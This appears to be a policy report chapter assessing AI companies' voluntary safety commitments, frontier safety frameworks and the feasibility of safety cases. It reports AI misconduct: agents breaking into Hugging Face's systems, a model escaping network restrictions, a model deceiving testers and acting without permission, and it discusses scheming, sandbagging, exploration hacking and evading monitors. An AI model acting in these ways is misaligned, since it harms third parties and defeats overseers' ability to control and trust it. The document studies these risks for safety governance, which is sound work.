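The commitments do not oblige a company to submit a safety case, or any other document, to a regulator before it releases a model. The closest commitment is a promise to "demonstrate" responsible development by publishing a safety framework. The text describes the commitments as voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking them.

Some who welcomed the commitments saw them as a first step. In the government's press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

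The government was less forthcoming. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department responsible for AI said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). There was some reason to ask, because four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give AISI that access.

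Some governments abroad have since attached legal consequences to developers' frameworks. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be hard to prove against a company that has promised only that it "may consider" pausing development.

### How well have companies kept their word?

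The only promise with a deadline was that companies would publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), just four companies had done so by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Magic had not yet signed the commitments.

Many of the rest published close to the deadline. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. Successive versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, together with the SaferAI study, show how the 20 signatories had done by late 2025:

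- Ten companies had a framework on METR's list soon after the summit. They were the four early ones, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon.
- xAI had only a draft at that point, and released its final version in August 2025.
- Nvidia, which had signed just before the deadline, published in time for a METR report in March.
- IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices.
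- Six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, the same number as in the last two groups combined. The eight include all three Chinese signatories. The commitments apply only to frontier systems, so a company without a frontier model could say it has little to assess, but it still promised to publish.

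Checking only whether a company published something is also a lenient test of compliance. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. All the risk thresholds were vague.

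The SaferAI scores were low too, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose an ambitious standard, so the figures do not mean that companies kept only a fifth of their promises. The researchers also read only the frameworks, and some companies may do more than they write down. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The comparison between companies is more informative. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each point would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

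Some of the gaps relate directly to the Seoul commitments. In commitment VI, companies promised to assign roles and responsibilities for managing risk, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The signatories also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They also found that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell sensible revisions from backtracking.

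xAI went furthest. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and it did so without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final framework followed in August, with the thresholds removed.

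## Do developers' own frameworks call for safety cases, and what have they published?

Google DeepMind formally requires a safety case before releasing its most dangerous models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which contain much of the same material as a safety case. OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. All three companies leave the final judgement to their own managers or governing bodies.

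| Company and document | When the company writes it | Who reviews it | Who decides | What governments see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, safety case | When a model reaches a critical level of capability | An internal "governance function" | The same function | Information about serious unmitigated risks, but only as an aim |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Company staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and a trust | The published version |
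| OpenAI, reports under its Preparedness Framework | Before release at High capability, and during development at Critical | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | What OpenAI shares by agreement, such as early access to GPT-6 Astra for AISI |
| OpenAI, safety documents for training | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Several senior leaders | The same leaders, each with a veto | No reported role |

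### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first framework (May 2024) included a "safety case with red team validation" as one of several levels of protection for a dangerous model. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the safety case process to all critical capabilities. The company would make a model with any of these capabilities generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case.

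The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company has to write one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. One such level is the ability to do the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

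Staff test each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. They set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model is less likely to reach that level unnoticed between tests. When a model reaches a critical level, staff develop safeguards, try to defeat them and assess the remaining risk. The safety case supplements that assessment. If the company later learns something that materially changes the argument, staff must submit the revised case for another review.

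Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without further protections, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then has to assess the risk periodically but does not have to write a safety case. AISI's plan for safety cases in 2024 concentrated on loss of control, so the missing requirement concerns the area AISI considered most important.

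The requirement also depends on what Google DeepMind does with the model. Where the risk is misuse by outsiders, the company needs an approved safety case only for external release, and can keep training the model and using it internally without one. Where the risk comes from the model's ability to do AI research, it also needs one for high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research.

Google DeepMind may also take competitors' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the company can argue that its own release adds little risk. That may well be true, but it could be true of several companies at once while the total risk remained high, and a regulator would probably care more about the total.

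The framework does not identify the members of the "governance function". A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's lower capability levels and stronger security but calls its governance section thin. It also finds that the company still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

Governments may learn very little from this process. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model that has reached a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If the safety case succeeds, the company will consider the risk mitigated, so this aim would no longer apply and officials would have no opportunity to check the argument.

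### Anthropic

Anthropic used the phrase "affirmative cases" in its early sketch of the rules for ASL-4, a level of protection intended for models more dangerous than those of the time. In October 2024 it adopted part of the idea. Staff no longer had to run a fixed list of tests, but had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the company's danger thresholds. This is an inability argument, and Anthropic says in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that safety case methods inspired the new process. The 2024 version also kept Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

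Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy, now at version 3.4, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

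The recommendations for the industry closely resemble a list of top-level claims. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Another recommended argument is that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until then, it does not promise to meet the recommendations by itself.

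Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
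- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But it decides for itself whether either situation has arisen, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and telling the reader to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many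 people had relied on when making important decisions.

Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to hold a model back if its safety argument could not show that the safeguards were adequate, but under the new one it can usually report the problem and continue.

Risk Reports are the main place for Anthropic to do so. It publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It does not write one for each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

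Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic may send them the report up to a week after it goes to the board and then gives them 30 days to comment, so their comments can come too late to affect the decision.

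### OpenAI

OpenAI's existing framework requires something similar to a safety case, though it does not use that term for its main documents. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the Critical threshold could create new routes. Staff send written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

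OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models with High capability must meet this standard before release, and models with Critical capability must also meet it during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release them. The advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

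Events in summer 2026 strained this framework. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its safety rules were out of date and was rewriting them.

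OpenAI set out a more ambitious approach on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

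Its guidelines give a fairly clear idea of the evidence it would expect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* divides the technical measures into three groups:

- For alignment, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. If that figure passes a set limit, the run should not go ahead.
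- For containment, they should use versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, so that staff can find and close the gaps.
- For monitoring, they should watch the agents' actions live and keep records that nobody can alter afterwards. The system should alert a member of staff and be able to pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI also proposed having several senior people review the argument, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

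The veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, because the head of safety could stop a run that everyone else supported. The use of performance reviews is harder to judge, because it gives managers a reason to take the safety case seriously but could also discourage them from recording bad news.

OpenAI's guidelines largely address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues about safety cases written for a release, because they apply during training. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the measures would be enough but thought full implementation would be an enormous improvement.

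By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. It has shown that it will stop important work. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

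OpenAI's leaders have since suggested an industry-wide rule under which companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is very close to a trigger for a safety case, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

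OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator could not safely let a company use such a figure to decide whether it had to submit a safety case.

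### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

These four companies' 2025 frameworks give safety cases no comparable role. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold and not to release one that reached the high threshold. Microsoft left the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates. Amazon required staff to tell senior leaders when a model passed a critical threshold, and promised not to deploy that model without appropriate safeguards.

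xAI relied more on test scores. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark of honesty. In a safety case, xAI would have to explain why a model that lies 49% of the time on the benchmark is honest enough to release.

### Do the published documents make a case?

The clearest example of a published safety case from a leading developer is a piece of research. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers set out an argument that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The four parts of a safety case are easy to find:

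- The scope is severe harm from scheming by a model in real use. Misuse by people falls outside it.
- The objective is that the model should be "almost certainly" incapable of causing such harm.
- The argument is that a scheming model would need stealth, to get round oversight, and situational awareness, to understand its own position. A model that lacks these abilities cannot scheme successfully.
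- The evidence comes from five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. None of the frontier models that the researchers tested performed at a worrying level.

This is a proper inability argument, and critics can see where to challenge it. The most doubtful step is generalising from the tests to the real world, because the researchers must assume that a model that fails 16 tests would also fail in the many situations they did not test, and that it was not hiding its abilities.

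Outside researchers reviewed this safety case in 2026 and found substantial problems that the company's own researchers had not reported. These problems affected both what the safety case covered and how far a decision-maker could rely on it. The review is good evidence for making safety cases public, and it also shows that a well-structured argument can be much weaker than it looks.

In October 2025, Anthropic published something similar about a particular model, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company claimed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but disagreed about the strength of some arguments and the relevance of some evidence. That combination should worry anyone who wants to rely on a written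 case, because the case is supposed to show why its conclusion is true. If reviewers agree for their own reasons, their agreement supports the conclusion more than it supports the argument.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic now has to publish are broader. Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, each model's test results, and the protections in place and how well they work. It must also explain its reasoning about each threat and the overall risk, and disclose noteworthy cases in which its practice differed from what it had described in the previous report. That disclosure is valuable because a safety case often assumes that a company will operate its safeguards as described.

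Of the four parts, the objective is the weakest. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it doesn't have to show that the risks are below a set level. It could conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world and still go ahead, partly because competitors' models would pose a similar risk anyway. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it knows about its competitors. These conditions are useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for promising to admit when the absolute risk is significant. But a reviewer who applied the usual definition of a safety case would still have to reject such a report.

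System cards tend to have the opposite weakness, with plenty of evidence but less visible argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a two-page safety overview. OpenAI arranges the chapters that follow by subject, not as steps towards a top-level claim. The subjects include jailbreaks, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, which is how easily monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

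Some of the evidence would fit well into a safety case. OpenAI tested whether Astra would decline to exploit a honeypot, a deliberately placed temptation, while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. The second test is particularly relevant because its evidence comes from a setting where OpenAI's staff use the model.

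OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no maximum probability of harm, so it lacks an objective that an outsider could check. In 2025, OpenAI said that it had strengthened the requirements for meeting the standard. Two careful reviewers could still read the same results on Astra's hacking abilities and safeguards and disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and nothing in the standard would resolve their disagreement.

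The card also includes outside evaluations by AISI, which tested Astra's alignment and monitorability, and Apollo Research, which tested its alignment. Their results take up about four pages in total, compared with about 27 for OpenAI's own work on monitorability alone, though a short independent result may be worth more than a long internal one. Both organisations evaluated the model, which is a different task from reviewing OpenAI's argument for releasing it.

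### What companies can withdraw

Capability thresholds and testing have spread most widely. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared twelve such policies. Developers typically plan to test their models during training and before and after deployment. Written assessments and approval by senior managers are also common among the largest companies. For companies that already follow these practices, a British law requiring any of them would mostly make them compulsory.

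Independent review of the whole argument is much rarer. Anthropic describes its plans for outside review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Its policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

The promise to stop is the easiest part to withdraw, and Anthropic withdrew its own in February because of competition. Competitive pressure is also visible in OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements and in Google DeepMind's comparisons with rivals' models. This doesn't make the companies insincere, since a company that expects its competitors to carry on regardless has a real reason not to bind itself. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of that reason.

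Companies can change smaller provisions quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April it strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the trust its power to request reviews. In July it narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's board approves such changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish a record of them, so outsiders can see the changes but cannot prevent them.

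Some of what developers publish is now based on legal requirements, and they can rewrite it only within the limits those laws set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance document.

According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give the companies a common definition of a safety case and a common test for accepting one. Each company could leave, unless a law required it to follow the body's standards.

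## Can a convincing safety case be written for a frontier model today?

A developer can write a fairly convincing safety case for a model that is too weak to do serious harm, as long as the case covers only one kind of risk. The most capable models need other arguments, and AISI's examples of these depend on rough estimates or unfinished research. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) judged that a complete case, covering every risk over a model's whole life, did not seem feasible. AISI's later examples have filled in parts of such a case without completing one.

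### Arguing that the model is too weak

Goemans and colleagues wrote the cyber template that AISI published in December 2024. They focused on cyberattacks because researchers understand those risks comparatively well, and they used an inability argument because it is the simplest kind.

The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on this because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm, so a figure would make the method look more rigorous than it is.

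The developer starts by listing risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help an attacker carry those out is unlikely to help with harder ones.

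Nobody can safely test a model on real infrastructure, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. These are easy to mark, because the model either finds the text or does not. To decide which score would be worrying, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search.

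The developer then runs the tests. It can let the model work alone, or give it to people and measure how much better they do with it. The argument ends with a claim that evidence can support directly, for example that the system did not score above the apprentice level on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks.

The developer also has to defend an assumption at each stage: that it chose the right risk models, that the tasks resemble real attacks, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. Goemans and colleagues record the main doubts as "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. A developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks its model does badly. A hostile state may have better data than the testers and could use it to train the model to be more capable.

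Novel attacks need separate treatment, because the developer cannot list attacks that nobody has invented. Instead, it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues criticised this part of the template for its missing argument. Goemans and colleagues do give a reason in their text, but it does not establish their claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack. Monitoring might show that the developer would notice one, which is a weaker claim. They also concede that harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

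### When models pass the tests

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. AISI says confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger thresholds. A small error in the tests or thresholds could reverse the conclusion for a model just below a threshold, but would matter little for one far below it.

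The strongest models probably no longer have this margin in cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, models completed around half of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, and a model that can do that may already help a non-expert perform like an apprentice. At the pace of improvement AISI had measured by February 2026, a developer whose current model handles tasks half as long as those at its danger threshold could have a new model at the threshold in under five months. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which rules out an inability argument for that model.

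A developer could still make the argument by raising the threshold, for example by asking whether the model can match an expert. But the template is designed to start from the easiest ways of doing harm, so a developer that drops those has to explain why they no longer matter or show that something else prevents them.

Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, was very unlikely in the models of the time. Their main protection against it was fine-tuning the model on examples of successful solutions. This should make it hard for a sandbagging model to keep failing, unless its abilities had suddenly jumped. They admitted that the method could fail, for instance if the model can use a better solution than the one in the examples, because training on the examples may not reveal it.

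A low score is evidence of weakness only if the model was trying, so a developer has to support that assumption with separate evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The assumption needs much more support now that an agent in AISI's sandbox has worked out which institute was running it.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise divides safety cases about misuse into an inability case for weak models and a "control safety case", based on protective measures, for capable ones.

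Companies report how hard their safeguards are to defeat, but seldom say how much risk remains. AISI's example of a safeguard argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), sets out how a developer could estimate the remaining risk from how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

Their imaginary developer offers an AI assistant through an API. Without safeguards, the assistant would give meaningful help to a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend) trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and fixes those weaknesses daily. The developer's top-level claim is that these safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, which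 it could express in deaths or financial damage per year.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer pays the testers well for success, because a half-hearted red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Banning testers' accounts would slow the work, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a real user would need to get another account. The resulting curve shows how much time a person must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of answers.

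The developer feeds this curve into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which calculates the expected yearly harm as:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. To find the harm that the assistant adds, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

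The red team's results change *p(t)*. A novice who makes *Q* requests per unit of time would need time *r/Q* to make *r* requests of an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards takes a further *E(r)*, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after *r/Q + E(r)*. The safeguards delay success without making it impossible, and some people give up before they reach it.

An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and each has a 10% chance of success after ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and no chance before that. If half of them are willing to spend ten weeks, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5 a year. Suppose safeguards then add 20 weeks, and only one novice in 20 would keep trying for the full 30 weeks. The expected number falls to 0.05 a year. If novices would have managed 0.02 successes a year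 without an assistant, the assistant adds 0.03 a year, which the developer multiplies by the damage from each success.

The red team keeps working after release, because other people will look for weaknesses too. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough. It took that long because they assumed that an attempt to cause harm takes at least two weeks and often much longer. If someone could do the same harm within days, a month would be far too slow.

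Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious. They assume, for instance, that the number of attempts each year is fixed, and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time. Their outline of the safety case relies on expert judgement to support the assumptions, the parameters and the choice of harmful requests. The final number looks more objective than it is, but the method lets reviewers see which judgements to question.

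AISI's own tests give some reason for concern about the measured part, because its red-teamers needed only several hours to get past the newer models' safeguards. A delay that short would make almost no difference to a novice's attempt lasting months. Getting past the safeguards would take novices longer, because AISI's testers are experts and a developer can repair a weakness once it finds it. But a developer using this argument would have to show that novices need weeks, including those who buy or copy someone else's work.

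The example also covers only novices and one route to harm. The developer has to claim separately that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, such as by helping experts. This is an inability argument, which gets harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues say the method suits risks with few routes to harm better than risks with many, because the red team cannot test requests for every route, which is a particular problem for cyberattacks.

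AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that developers could also argue from society's resilience, for example because critical infrastructure has become harder to attack. In the uplift model, this would lower either an attack's chance of success or the damage it does. But the developer would be relying on other people to keep its product safe, because most of that work would be outside its control.

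### Arguing that the model will behave well

Safeguards against misuse address harm caused by users. If a highly capable model might cause harm on its own, the developer could argue that the model will not take seriously harmful actions even though it is able to. This is called an alignment argument, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the first detailed sketch of one.

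They chose a favourable setting, in which an AI company uses an agent to do AI research slightly better than humans can. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked results that lead the company to make a dangerous mistake.

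Staff may be unable to tell whether such a paper is right, so they cannot simply reward good answers in training. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who won. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer will lose because the opponent can expose its flaws, which makes honesty the best strategy. The developer then has to defend four claims:

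- Training has taught the systems to play the game about as well as they can, so that neither could do better by changing its strategy.
- When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps judging the agent's actions by debate and retraining it.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that number of errors.

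The last claim involves a simple calculation. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and makes errors in 0.1% of them, it will make an average of ten errors per run. If effective sabotage would require 100 bad actions, the developer has a wide margin. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, because a deceptive agent might save its errors for when they would do the most damage. Their argument also requires each run to be separate, so that the agent cannot spread its sabotage over several papers.

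Buhl and colleagues list five main areas of open problems, the first of which is the design of the debate. A debater may win with an "obfuscated argument", a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with the computing power available. They hoped that a new form of debate would prevent this, but it works only on questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the answer. They do not know how often that condition holds.

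Debate also needs more testing. In earlier experiments, it made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap. The second kind of experiment is closer to the case that matters, in which the judge can see the evidence but struggles to understand it.

Exploration hacking is a more serious gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. It could then appear to be playing as well as it can while deliberately withholding arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

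It remains unclear how to extend the argument to settings where a single bad action could be disastrous, and whether a model that answers honestly will also act safely. Buhl and colleagues left two of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty and concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". AISI's November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister warned about the limits of current safety techniques and gives no reason to think these gaps have closed.

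### Could a mathematical proof fill the gap?

Some researchers would rather prove that a system is safe than infer it from tests. A proof could in principle rule out behaviour that no practical amount of testing would reveal. Goemans and colleagues cite work on "guaranteed safe AI" by Dalrymple and colleagues, who want AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". In its 2024 plan, AISI reported that advocates of asymptotic or formal proofs consider them necessary for a sufficient level of safety. It added that most frontier developers did not use these approaches, and that it was unclear whether they could scale to frontier models.

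A formal proof derives what a system can and cannot do from an exact description of it. The debate sketch relies instead on asymptotic proofs, which show where a method leads as conditions approach an ideal. In one existing result, debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect play could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on an enormous class of problems, including many the judge could never solve alone. Real models have limited computing power and play imperfectly, so a developer still needs evidence that its own model comes close enough to the ideal.

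Formal proofs are difficult for a different reason: someone has to state in mathematical terms what the system must not do. That might be manageable for a rule such as "do not send data out of this building", but "do not help anyone cause a catastrophe" would require a mathematical description of people, computers and much of the world. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted whether they are practical even for more modest software. A proof about one component, such as the software that seals off the agent's data centre, looks more realistic. It would support one claim in a safety case, and the developer would need other evidence for the rest.

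### How confident can a developer be?

In the GovAI example from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of a catastrophe had to be below one in ten million. Without a proof, a developer relying on observation would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the system meets this limit. If the true yearly probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 10⁻⁷, so *n* must be at least ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or about 30 million.

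A million systems could accumulate those years in 30 calendar years. But a million copies of one model share the same flaws, so they do not count as a million separate trials. The developer would also have replaced the model long before the trial ended.

The developer therefore has to combine many smaller claims, and doubts about them add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the claims are not independent, the chance is between 75% and 95%.

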